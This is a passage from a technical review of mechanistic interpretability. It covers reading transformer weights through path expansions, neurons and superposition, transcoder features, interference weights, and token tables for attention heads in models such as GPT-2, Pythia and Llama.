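One remedy is to keep only the short paths. Just 9,649 paths have at most two heads, but each still has a table of 2.5 billion entries.

Dong and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect short paths to dominate. They studied networks of attention layers without a residual stream, so that every path passes through every layer. Under certain limits on the size of the weights and inputs, and ignoring constants, each layer cubes the differences between the vectors at different positions. A difference of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001 after one layer and to a billionth after two, so a long path writes nearly the same vector at every position. Dong and colleagues inferred that models with a residual stream rely heavily on short paths, and their experiments supported this.

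The inference isn't conclusive. The differences shrink so quickly because each layer computes its attention patterns from vectors that are already nearly identical. But in a model with a residual stream, even a long path uses attention patterns computed from the full stream, where the vectors can remain quite different.

Work reviewed in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) showed that LayerNorm can keep the vectors at different positions distinct. Dong and colleagues had earlier argued that LayerNorm can't prevent the collapse, because folding it into the weights gives a formula of the same form. But the folded weights depend on the input.

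Elhage and colleagues found that paths through two heads hardly affected the loss in their two-layer model, but they expected such paths to matter more in larger models. One could test this with their ablation method, without listing the paths. Measuring the total effect of each path length in a twelve-layer attention-only model would take only 14 runs. However, the result would be an average over some chosen text, and it wouldn't show which paths of each length matter most.

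*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports a related measurement on a vision transformer, an image classifier. It groups paths by whether they pass through a head or skip the attention layer in each of two chosen blocks. Paths that used a head in at most one of the blocks carried most of the output. Paths that used heads in both had a small net effect because positive and negative contributions of similar size cancelled.

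It may be possible to ignore long paths as a whole but not one at a time, because their effects can cancel. If one group of paths adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 4.9, leaving out both changes the logit by 0.1, but leaving out only the second changes it by 4.9. The measurement comes from an image classifier with MLP layers, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

### Attention patterns inside attention scores

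The counts above hold attention fixed. If attention varies, the terms themselves change with the text, which is a more serious problem than the number of terms.

The key-side term of a second-layer head shows why. Leaving out LayerNorm, its contribution to the score for source $j$ from destination $i$ is

$$\sum_{k \le j} A^{h_1}_{jk}\;\, t_i^T \big(W_E^T W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\big)\, t_k$$

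The matrix in brackets is a fixed table with a row for each present token and a column for each token that $h_1$ might have moved. But the score is an average of entries from this table, weighted by $A^{h_1}_{jk}$, which comes from a softmax over the text up to position $j$. If $h_1$ attends entirely to the previous token, only the $k = j-1$ term remains and the score is a single entry that we can look up, which is how the induction head became readable.

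The toy induction head from earlier shows how much depends on this. Its matching matrix was $5I$ and its copying matrix $3I$, and on the text "START A B C A" it predicted B. Keep all of the second head's weights and the first head's OV matrix, but let the first head divide its attention equally between the previous token and the present one:

| Position | Token | First head moves | Score | Weight |
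|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | START | START | 0 | 0.03 |
| 2 | A | half START, half A | 2.5 | 0.32 |
| 3 | B | half A, half B | 2.5 | 0.32 |
| 4 | C | half B, half C | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5 | A | half C, half A | 2.5 | 0.32 |

The second head now adds 0.95 to the logit of B and 1.90 to the logit of A. It is no longer an induction head and mostly repeats the current token, though the matching and copying tables have not changed.

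In the 2021 model, the first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token. This preference came from position, so $A^{h_1}$ was nearly the same on every text. If a first-layer head instead attended to, say, the most recent verb, the weights would still give us the table, but which of its entries mattered would depend on where the verbs were and on their relative attention scores.

The attention scores in a third layer contain second-layer attention patterns, which are softmax outputs of scores that contain first-layer patterns. Changing one early token can change all of these scores and patterns. Beyond the first layer, the expansion of the attention scores is still correct, but we can't calculate some of the numbers in it until we choose a text.

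### Formulas for the whole model

One response is to choose a text and accept the dependence on it. Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, write an entire transformer, including its MLP layers and LayerNorm, as a single linear operation on its input. For a text of $n$ tokens and a model of width $d$, the operation is a tensor with four indices: output position, output coordinate, input position and input coordinate. To build it, they go through these steps:

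1. Run the model on the text and record the attention patterns, the LayerNorm variances and the activations in the MLP layers.
2. Hold all of these fixed, which makes every layer linear (apart from biases, which they track separately).
3. Multiply the layers together.

This extends Elhage and colleagues' freezing of attention patterns to every nonlinear part of the model. Multiplying whole layers also avoids listing the paths, since the resulting tensor is their sum. The tensor reproduces the model's output exactly for the text in question.

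With 2,048 tokens and a width of 768, the tensor has about $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ entries, or 10 terabytes at 4 bytes each. Atad and colleagues therefore calculated only the part for one output position, and tested models only up to about a billion parameters.

How well does the tensor for one text describe the model on another? They proved a bound on the error when the input changes from $X$ to $X + \epsilon$. If $F$ is the model and $T_X$ the tensor for $X$, the error is at most

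$$\lVert T_X \rVert\,\lVert \epsilon \rVert + \lVert F(X+\epsilon) - F(X) \rVert$$

The second part is exactly the error from assuming that the output didn't change, so the bound doesn't show that the tensor is more accurate than that assumption.

Their experiment on relations is more informative. They averaged the tensors of three examples of a relation, such as the one between "teacher" and "school", and applied the average to new subjects. For most relations in Pythia-1B, this matched the model's own answer more often than an earlier linear method did, though for some, both methods were close to guessing. The texts within each relation had the same number of tokens and much the same form, so the result shows that a tensor can work on very similar inputs.

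*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead breaks a model down without choosing a text. It rewrites a model with $L$ blocks as $2^L$ paths, one for each choice of blocks to use or skip, plus a remainder for whatever the paths leave out. This is difficult because a nonlinear block acts on a sum of earlier outputs. In the simplest version, a weighted average of $f(x_1)$ and $f(x_2)$ stands in for $f(x_1 + x_2)$. If $f$ squares its input, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 2, the true value is 9. With equal weights, the average is 2.5 and the remainder is 6.5. The total is always exact, but most of it can be in the remainder. More elaborate versions use Taylor series, but even then the remainder needn't vanish.

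With this method, Chen and colleagues extracted tables of two- and three-token patterns from models with billions of parameters without running them on any text. They used only very short paths and ignored position vectors. In the first layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model, they identified heads for phrases such as "for ... purposes" and "into account". When they removed four of these heads one at a time, the relevant logits fell each time, by between 0.0001 and 0.157. They attribute the uneven effects partly to other components that support the same predictions and partly to the paths they left out.

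## MLP layers, neurons and overlapping features

Elhage and colleagues noted that the MLP layers, which attention-only models leave out, hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. For example, with a residual stream of width 768, the attention heads in one layer have about 2.4 million weights. The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, each with 768 input weights and 768 output weights, for a total of about 4.7 million. Reading the attention heads can therefore account for at most a third of the parameters, and in practice accounts for less, because many heads read the output of MLP layers.

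### Where the multiplication stops

The path expansion still works as far as the neurons' inputs. In a one-layer model, the MLP layer reads the present token's embedding plus whatever the heads have added to it. Write $W_I^m$ for the neurons' input weights and $W_O^m$ for their output weights (the superscript distinguishes the latter from a head's $W_O$). Leaving out LayerNorm and biases, the inputs to the neurons at position $i$ are

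$$a_i = W_I^m W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_I^m W_{OV}^h W_E\; t_j$$

This is the formula for the logits of a one-layer attention-only model, with $W_I^m$ in place of $W_U$. The table $W_I^m W_E$ has a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and each entry is how much the present token raises or lowers that neuron's input. The table $W_I^m W_{OV}^h W_E$ does the same for tokens that head $h$ attends to. A model with 12 heads has 13 such tables, so each neuron has 650,000 entries. Elhage and colleagues compared the heads to relative positions in an image-recognition network, where a neuron has separate weights for each relative position, such as one pixel up and to the left.

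The outputs of the last MLP layer are just as easy to read. Each neuron has a column in $W_U W_O^m$ that gives the effect of one unit of its activation on every logit, up to the final LayerNorm scale.

The obstacle is the activation function $f$ that turns a neuron's input into its output. To split a neuron's output into one term per path, we would need $f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)$. Matrix multiplication has this property, but activation functions don't. ReLU, for example, returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the present token contributes 2 to a neuron's input, and a token that some head attends to contributes −3. The total is −1, so the neuron outputs 0. If we passed the two contributions through ReLU separately and added the results, we would get 2.

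Now suppose that each unit of this neuron's output adds 1.5 to the logit of "mind". The neuron adds nothing, because ReLU turns its total input of −1 into 0. Treating the paths separately would give 3, and multiplying the weights straight through as if there were no activation function would give −1.5. The models that Elhage and colleagues had in mind use GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that has the same problem. GeLU returns −0.16 for the total of −1, while its outputs for the separate paths add up to 1.95.

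Attention is also nonlinear, but it becomes linear once the attention patterns are frozen. TensorLens also freezes neurons, which is possible because on a given text each ReLU neuron either passes its input on or blocks it. A layer with 12 heads has 12 attention patterns, and a description like "attends to the previous token" may fit a head on every text. But a layer with 3,072 neurons has $2^{3072}$ possible combinations of passing and blocking neurons at each position. To predict which combination will occur, we need to know what the neurons respond to.

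### Reading neurons one at a time

Elhage and colleagues therefore proposed ending each path at a neuron and starting a new one there, as researchers had done with image models. This means working out what each neuron represents, then using the weights to see what drives it and what it affects. The weight from a neuron in one layer to a neuron in a later layer is the dot product of the first neuron's output weights and the second's input weights. No activation function comes between them, so this product is exact, again apart from LayerNorm.

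There were reasons to expect individual neurons to be readable. We can rotate a model's residual stream without changing its output, as long as we adjust the weights to match, but this doesn't work for neurons because ReLU acts on each one separately. Suppose two neurons have inputs 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating them back gives 1 and −1. Since the choice of axes affects the result, there is some reason to expect training to line up meaningful quantities with single neurons. An MLP layer also has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so there should be less need for one neuron to represent several features.

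Elhage and colleagues found it much harder to form hypotheses about neurons than about heads. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In early 2023, Chris Olah called the lack of progress on MLP layers their paper's biggest weakness. By then, other researchers had also found that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known polysemantic neuron is in the image model InceptionV1 and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

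Polysemantic neurons make weights ambiguous. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of two neurons that each encode five features, where the single weight between them governs 25 connections between features.

Superposition was the leading explanation. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* keeps the two ideas apart, since polysemanticity is something researchers observe and superposition is a theory about why it occurs. According to the theory, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This works well if only a few features are active at a time. For example, two dimensions have room for three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, take the dot product with its direction and apply ReLU:

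| Active features | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature comes out exactly right, two active features come out at half strength, and three cancel out. If features are rarely active, the first case is by far the most common, and the errors matter little. But each of the two coordinates responds to at least two features, so neither has a simple meaning.

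### The case that most neurons have one main job

Measurements from 2023 suggested that very few neurons could be interpreted. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* scored the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An automated project at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata cites both results but disputes the conclusion most people drew from them. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, started the OpenAI project and helped write *Zoom In*, which introduced the idea of superposition.

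The essay's main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Neurons in such models can have negative as well as positive activations, so Cammarata treats the two signs, or "poles", separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These numbers depend on how many weak activations one counts and how broadly one defines a job. For instance, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

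Cammarata argues that many neurons that seem to detect a mixture of features began by detecting one and then extended to others. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata found that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share.

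The experiments on image models are the most direct test of superposition. If a shortage of neurons makes networks combine unrelated features in the same neuron, smaller networks should do this more. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had broader neurons rather than more mixed ones. For example, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car. The improvements also made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where almost none had been before, without changing the model size or training data. This is good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for that network, but less direct evidence about language models.

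Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, made more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. They found that:

- Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%.
- Most neurons had a single computational role, or one role that mattered far more than any other.
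- Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description, for the range where the neuron fires strongly, undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

Telling strong examples from random text is fairly easy, so the simulation result is more impressive than the 95% figure. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

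In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons write as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In work at Anthropic, the researchers found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

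This matters for reading weights because a neuron always adds its activation times one fixed vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steered models with these vectors about as well as trained methods did. They also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, and built auditing methods that use the weights to find behaviour that fine-tuning added.

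But a model may have readable neurons and still use too many of them for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons per token each of 23 open models must keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons.

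The news report on Cammarata's essay also quotes sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Tigges and colleagues have since published measurements that partly address Potts's objection. Hilton's point still holds, because knowing each neuron's main function is far from knowing how billions of weights combine the neurons to produce an answer.

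If the new findings hold up, they revive the 2021 plan of reading neurons and the weights between them. The weights on either side of a neuron still can't simply be multiplied together, because even a neuron with one clear role has a nonlinear activation function. The researchers also learned what the neurons do largely by running models on text.

### Features in place of neurons

When neurons seemed unreadable, many researchers turned to features learned from a model's activations. For MLP layers, they often use a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the layer. It takes the layer's input, computes which of its thousands or millions of features are active, and adds up their output vectors to approximate the layer's output. Training keeps the number of active features small, so that each one is more likely to represent something recognisable.

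Each feature has a vector $r$ along which it reads from the residual stream and a vector $d$ that it writes. The weight from feature $a$ in an earlier layer to feature $b$ in a later one is

$$r_b^T d_a \quad\text{directly, or}\quad r_b^T\, W_{OV}^h\, d_a \quad\text{through head } h$$

These formulas are the same as those for neurons, with features as the units. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) inserts transcoders and sparse autoencoders into a model in this way. This makes the graph of the model's OV and MLP circuits strictly linear, so the effect of each feature can be calculated without approximation. The features still have activation functions, but reading the weights between features never requires multiplying through an activation function.

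In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic researchers replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a "cross-layer" transcoder, whose features can write to every later layer. They used it to draw an attribution graph for one prompt at a time. The weights between features are global, or the same for every text, so in principle one could instead tabulate them once and read the whole model from the table.

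*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders. The paper traced circuits directly on the neurons, which avoids the errors that come from approximating the MLP layers. But global tables have another problem, which remains when they use neurons.

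### Interference weights

Suppose a residual stream has only two dimensions. A feature for French text writes the vector (1, 0), and a feature for Java code writes (0.6, 0.8). In a later layer, two other features detect French and Java by reading along the same two vectors. Multiplying the vectors gives these weights:

| Earlier feature | Weight to later "French" | Weight to later "Java" |
|---|---|---|
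| French | 1 | 0.6 |
| Java | 0.6 | 1 |

The entries of 0.6 exist only because the two vectors overlap, though a reader could take them to mean that the model treats French text as evidence of Java code. Suppose each later feature subtracts 0.6 from its input and then applies ReLU. French text alone then gives 0.4 for "French" and 0 for "Java", so the overlap has no effect. If French and Java occur together, the overlap raises each later feature's activation from 0.4 to 1.

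Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied such weights in a model whose correct answer they knew. It had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. Each feature was active 2% of the time. With $x$ as the list of features, the model computes

$$h = Wx \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

The weights between features are the entries of the 100 × 100 matrix $U = W^T W$. Ideally $U$ would be the identity matrix, with each feature connected only to itself, but the identity has rank 100 and $U$ has rank at most 20.

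If every diagonal entry of $U$ is 1, the eigenvalues of $U$ add up to 100. At most 20 of them are nonzero, so the sum of their squares is at least $100^2/20 = 500$. For a symmetric matrix, that sum equals the sum of all the squared entries. The diagonal contributes 100, which leaves at least 400 for the 9,900 useless entries off the diagonal, so their typical size is at least $\sqrt{400/9900}$, or about 0.2. A model can make them smaller only by shrinking the diagonal entries too.

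Olah and colleagues trained the same toy model twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both versions, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. *Towards Monosemanticity* had found a similar pattern between two language models, which suggests that interference weights occur in real models too.

In this toy model, ignoring small weights would remove most of the interference. The researchers then built a harder case by putting 128 features into 16 dimensions and connecting some of them to other features. The useful weights and interference weights now overlapped in size, as they had seemed to in a real model's feature for text in base64, a data encoding. A cutoff that removed the interference would also have removed useful connections.

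The note discusses two main ways to define an interference weight. One compares each weight with the weight a model would learn if it didn't have to compress its features. The other removes the weight and checks whether the loss gets worse. Both take too much computation for large models, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. Anthropic's transcoders have tens of millions of features, and even ten million features form 100 trillion ordered pairs. The researchers also tried tests that need less computation, such as measuring a weight's average effect on the feature it feeds. These looked promising for keeping the most important useful weights, though the note describes all its results as preliminary.

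Olah and colleagues say they studied single prompts first mainly to avoid interference weights. An attribution graph multiplies each weight by the activation of the feature it comes from, so every weight from an inactive feature drops out. If 1,000 of ten million features are active, at most a million connections remain. On a French text without any Java, the graph would leave out the weight from "French" to "Java" because the later Java feature would be inactive. The drawback is that each graph explains only one prompt.

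It is also unclear whether we can safely ignore interference weights. Olah and colleagues thought they probably matter less for alignment than useful weights do, but weren't fully convinced. The weights are real connections, and they may be one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a network fail. A weight that has no effect on ordinary text could matter when an unusual input activates two features that rarely occur together.

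### Interference in a trained transformer

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* looked for the same thing in a one-layer transformer that has an MLP layer. Replacing that layer with a transcoder expands the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. Turner, Wu and Batson measured two properties of these weights. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss.

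The weight from "IN" to "utions", described earlier, was a clear case of interference. Large weights aren't always misleading. The largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text were sensible and helpful, but a feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights to Arabic characters.

Another feature shows that a list of direct weights sorted by size can be misleading. The feature responds strongly only to line breaks, mostly in program code. Yet its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, and the line break itself has only a weak positive weight. The position weights matter little because positions also contribute through attention, with nearly the opposite effect. The feature's main signal comes from attention to code tokens such as "public". Negative direct weights stop it from responding to other kinds of white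 space, which attend to much the same tokens.

The researchers next removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss, which was 3.38 for the full model:

| Weights removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Even after the last step, about 50 million weights remain for a model with a single layer. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights were helpful on average, though most only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimated that 2.43% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Removing interference is therefore not enough to make the table readable. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would allow a sparser description, such as one that groups tokens by language or part of speech.

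According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking models down completely into understandable components, but has since shifted to work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey mostly cites urgent practical needs, such as investigating misbehaving models, so the change isn't simply a response to interference weights.

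### A vocabulary that comes from the data

The rows and columns of an attention-only model's tables are tokens, which the tokenizer fixes in advance and which make up every possible input. Learned features are not fixed in advance and may not cover every input. To train a transcoder, researchers must run the model on a large amount of text, and they usually name a feature by looking at passages where it is active. They can then compute the weights between features without a forward pass, but they had to run the model to get the features that form the table's rows and columns.

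This limits what the weights can show about unfamiliar inputs. A transcoder is unlikely to learn a feature for something that never occurred in its training text. It also misses part of the MLP layer's output on ordinary text. Turner and colleagues had to add the missing part back as an error term to reproduce their model's predictions, and this term doesn't belong to any weight in the table. They also needed more data to decide which weights are interference, since they measured effectiveness over about 537 million tokens.

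Some researchers instead change the architecture to use bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of the same vector. These layers have no activation function, so their outputs expand exactly into terms for pairs of inputs, as attention scores do. Others split trained weight matrices into simple components, only a few of which matter on any given input.

The second approach doesn't remove the need for data either. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) points out that a matrix can usually be split in many ways, and that the weights alone don't show which split matches what the model does. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of a component that copies the first coordinate and another that copies the second. It is also the sum of components that copy any two perpendicular directions.

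Cao and colleagues used activations to choose between decompositions. They showed a judge model four texts on which one component was active and a fifth on which another was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the judge was right 62% of the time for their components and 20%, no better than chance, for those of an earlier method. Their method also trains the components of a matrix so that the active ones add up to that matrix's output. Adding this training signal also improved the earlier method, so using activations to choose the decomposition may not explain the whole difference.

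Neurons have an advantage here because they are already part of the model, so data is needed only to name them, not to find them. But neurons in different layers still connect through the narrower residual stream. With 3,072 neurons per layer and a residual stream width of 768, the matrix of direct weights between two MLP layers has 9.4 million entries but a rank of at most 768. Training can't set all those entries independently, so some connections between neurons are likely to be interference even if every neuron has a clear function.

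## Reading single heads in full-size models

Every head in an ordinary transformer has a QK matrix and an OV matrix, so one can multiply them out for GPT-2 or Llama just as for a toy model. The harder part is choosing what the rows and columns should stand for. In a one-layer attention-only model, they stand for tokens. A head halfway up a full-size model reads a residual stream that earlier attention and MLP layers have changed, and later layers process what it writes. Researchers have still used tokens to describe such heads, and have also used the singular vectors of the matrices and features learned from the model's activations.

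### Tokens in the first layer

The first attention layer is the easiest case because its input contains only a token and its position. Kamoda and colleagues took advantage of this in GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads per layer. GPT-2 adds a position vector $p$ to each token embedding $e$, and LayerNorm then divides the sum by its spread $\sigma$. GPT-2 also adds a bias to every query and key. The key bias shifts all the scores from a given destination by the same amount, so softmax ignores it, but the query bias $b_Q$ does matter. With $c = W_K^T b_Q$, and with the fixed parts of LayerNorm folded into the weights, the score is

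$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i + p_i)^T\, W_{QK}\, (e_j + p_j)}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{c^T (e_j + p_j)}{\sigma_j}$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms:

| Term (before dividing) | Depends on | Role in GPT-2's first layer |
|---|---|---|
| $e_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j$ | both tokens | links pieces of words and names in some heads |
| $p_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j$ | both positions | rises and falls in waves, and is high for nearby sources |
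| $p_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j$ | destination position, source token | small |
| $e_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j$ | destination token, source position | small |
| $c^T e_j$ | source token | favours rarer tokens, strongly in some heads |
| $c^T p_j$ | source position | rises steadily towards later positions |

The first term is the QK circuit of a one-layer model, with LayerNorm included. Kamoda and colleagues used it to look for detokenization, the reassembly of words that the tokenizer has split. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "sapiens" into " sap" and "iens". When the current token is "iens", the two highest-scoring sources for head 7, out of all 50,257 tokens, are " sap" and "Al", which would complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the same head's highest-scoring sources include " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

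To test whether this was typical, the researchers fixed each present token in turn, ranked all possible source tokens by this term, and compared the ranking with how often each pair of tokens occurs in a large collection of web text. They measured the agreement by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a token that precedes the present one in the text scores higher than one that doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Head 7 averaged 0.88, head 11 0.81 and head 6 0.79. Head 1 averaged only 0.40, because it gives its highest scores to copies of the present token, and words rarely repeat back to back.

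This is good evidence that head 7's scores reflect which tokens tend to be neighbours. It is weaker evidence for detokenization in particular, since the pair counts also include ordinary sequences of whole words. The comparison only required counting pairs in text, without any forward passes.

A head that joins word pieces also has to attend mostly to nearby tokens, or "iens" would attend to any " sap" in the document. The two terms that depend only on position create this bias. After softmax, the waves nearly vanish and most of the weight falls on the last few positions. Kamoda and colleagues checked this prediction by running GPT-2 on real text and averaging the attention from position 500. The average pattern was close to the prediction for head 7 but not for head 1. They attribute head 1's mismatch to its strong tendency to attend to identical tokens.

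So for one layer of a real language model, the weights give a fairly complete account of where heads attend. But Kamoda and colleagues can't yet explain from the weights how the model switches the mechanism off for words that are already a single token and so need no joining. The six terms are also specific to GPT-2's design. Recent models such as Llama 3 have no query bias and use rotary position embeddings.

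### Tokens in later layers

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, applied token tables to every layer of much larger models. Their method, MAPS, uses the OV circuit $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$, whose columns correspond to source tokens. To find heads that map countries to capitals, for example, they collected pairs such as France and Paris, and counted how often the right capital was near the top of the country's column. If $D_R$ is the set of pairs for a relation $R$, and $m_s$ is the column for source token $s$, a head's score is

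$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbf{1}\big[\,t \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } m_s\,\big]$$

Elhelo and Geva scored every head in six models on 20 relations, including translation, verb tenses, antonyms and the first letters of words. For most relations, $k$ was 10, or 25 in the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. For copying, it was 1, or 3 in Llama. A head counted as implementing a relation if it mapped at least 15% of the pairs correctly. Applying the same rule to the lowest entries instead of the highest identifies heads that suppress a relation.

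The 15% threshold is lenient. GPT-2's tokenizer leaves only 43 country–capital pairs in which both words are single tokens, so seven correct pairs are enough. A head that raised the same ten capitals whichever country it attended to would get ten pairs right and score 23%, without distinguishing between countries. Relations with few possible answers are even easier to pass, since a head that raised every pronoun after every noun could score 100% on matching nouns to pronouns.

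Elhelo and Geva compared the real heads with random matrices of similar size and spread. In five of the models, no random matrix passed. In GPT-2 xl, five out of 1,200 did, compared with 250 real heads. This rules out chance, but not heads that raise the same fixed list whatever the input, because random matrices are unlikely to favour capitals at all. The highest scores are stronger evidence against a fixed list. The best country-to-capital head in Pythia 12B scored 97%, while a fixed list of ten could reach only about 31% on the 32 pairs available for that model.

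MAPS computes its scores without running the model, but Elhelo and Geva ran the models to find out whether the scores were right. In one test, they gave each model prompts such as "This is a document about England", took each head's output at the last token, and checked whether "London" was among the tokens that this output raised most. They then calculated the correlation, across heads, between these results and the scores from the weights. These are some of the correlations for Llama-3.1 8B:

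| Relation | Head attends only to the subject | Head attends normally |
|---|---|---|
| Copying names | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Country to language | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Product to company | 0.46 | 0.49 |

For the first column, the researchers forced the heads to attend only to the subject of the prompt, so the QK circuit was not tested. Those correlations therefore mainly measure how well a token's place in the table stands in for the vector that the head reads, possibly dozens of layers later. It seems to be a good stand-in, since 16 of the 19 relations tested in this model had correlations between 0.71 and 0.95.

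When the heads could attend normally, most correlations in Llama stayed about as high, but the one for last letters fell to 0.36. Elhelo and Geva suggest that some heads do different things in different contexts. The drops were sometimes larger in other models. In Pythia 12B, the correlation for copying fell from 0.89 to 0.60.

For a second test, they removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation and measured how well the model answered questions that depend on it, such as "The capital of France is". These are some of the accuracies for Pythia 12B:

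| Relation | All heads | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Removing the country-to-capital heads did not reduce accuracy on unrelated tasks, which went from 0.89 to 0.90. Removing the heads for comparatives did broader damage, lowering accuracy on unrelated tasks from 0.92 to 0.63.

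This is strong evidence that the scores identify heads the model depends on. It doesn't show that the researchers found a small circuit for capitals, because they removed up to 150 heads at a time, while only 31 heads in Pythia 12B passed the threshold for this relation. In Llama-3.1, the effects were often smaller, but for 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than the effects on unrelated tasks or the effects of removing random heads.

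MAPS can also find heads that studies of particular tasks miss. It recovered the heads that earlier researchers had identified as moving names or retrieving capitals in two GPT-2 models, and in GPT-2 small it found 25 more heads with similar tables. But such a table shows only what a head would write if it attended to a country. Whether it ever does depends on $W_{QK}$, which MAPS doesn't use. The additional heads may be active in other situations, or they may rarely be active at all.

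To describe a head without choosing a relation first, Elhelo and Geva listed the 30 tokens whose vectors $W_{OV}$ lengthens most relative to their original length, and the five tokens that each of them raises most. They then asked GPT-4o whether there was a pattern, and it described one for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. One head maps a period of time to a longer one, such as day to month or month to year. Another completes word fragments such as "inhib". In a study with human judges, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time about whether there was a pattern.

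The success rate was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers but only 20–60% in the early and last ones. Early heads may pass on information that later layers need but that no single output token can express, so a table of tokens can't capture it.

### Passing embeddings through the first MLP layer

In every model except Llama-3.1 70B, Elhelo and Geva changed the table before reading it. They passed each token's embedding through the first LayerNorm and MLP layer, and used the result in place of the raw embedding:

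$$\tilde{W}_E = \mathrm{MLP}_1\big(\mathrm{LN}(W_E)\big) \qquad M = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \tilde{W}_E$$

Both functions act on each column of $W_E$ separately. Earlier studies used the same fix for heads that copy names and heads that map an item in a sequence to the next one. The fix doesn't apply to heads in the first layer, because they run before the first MLP layer.

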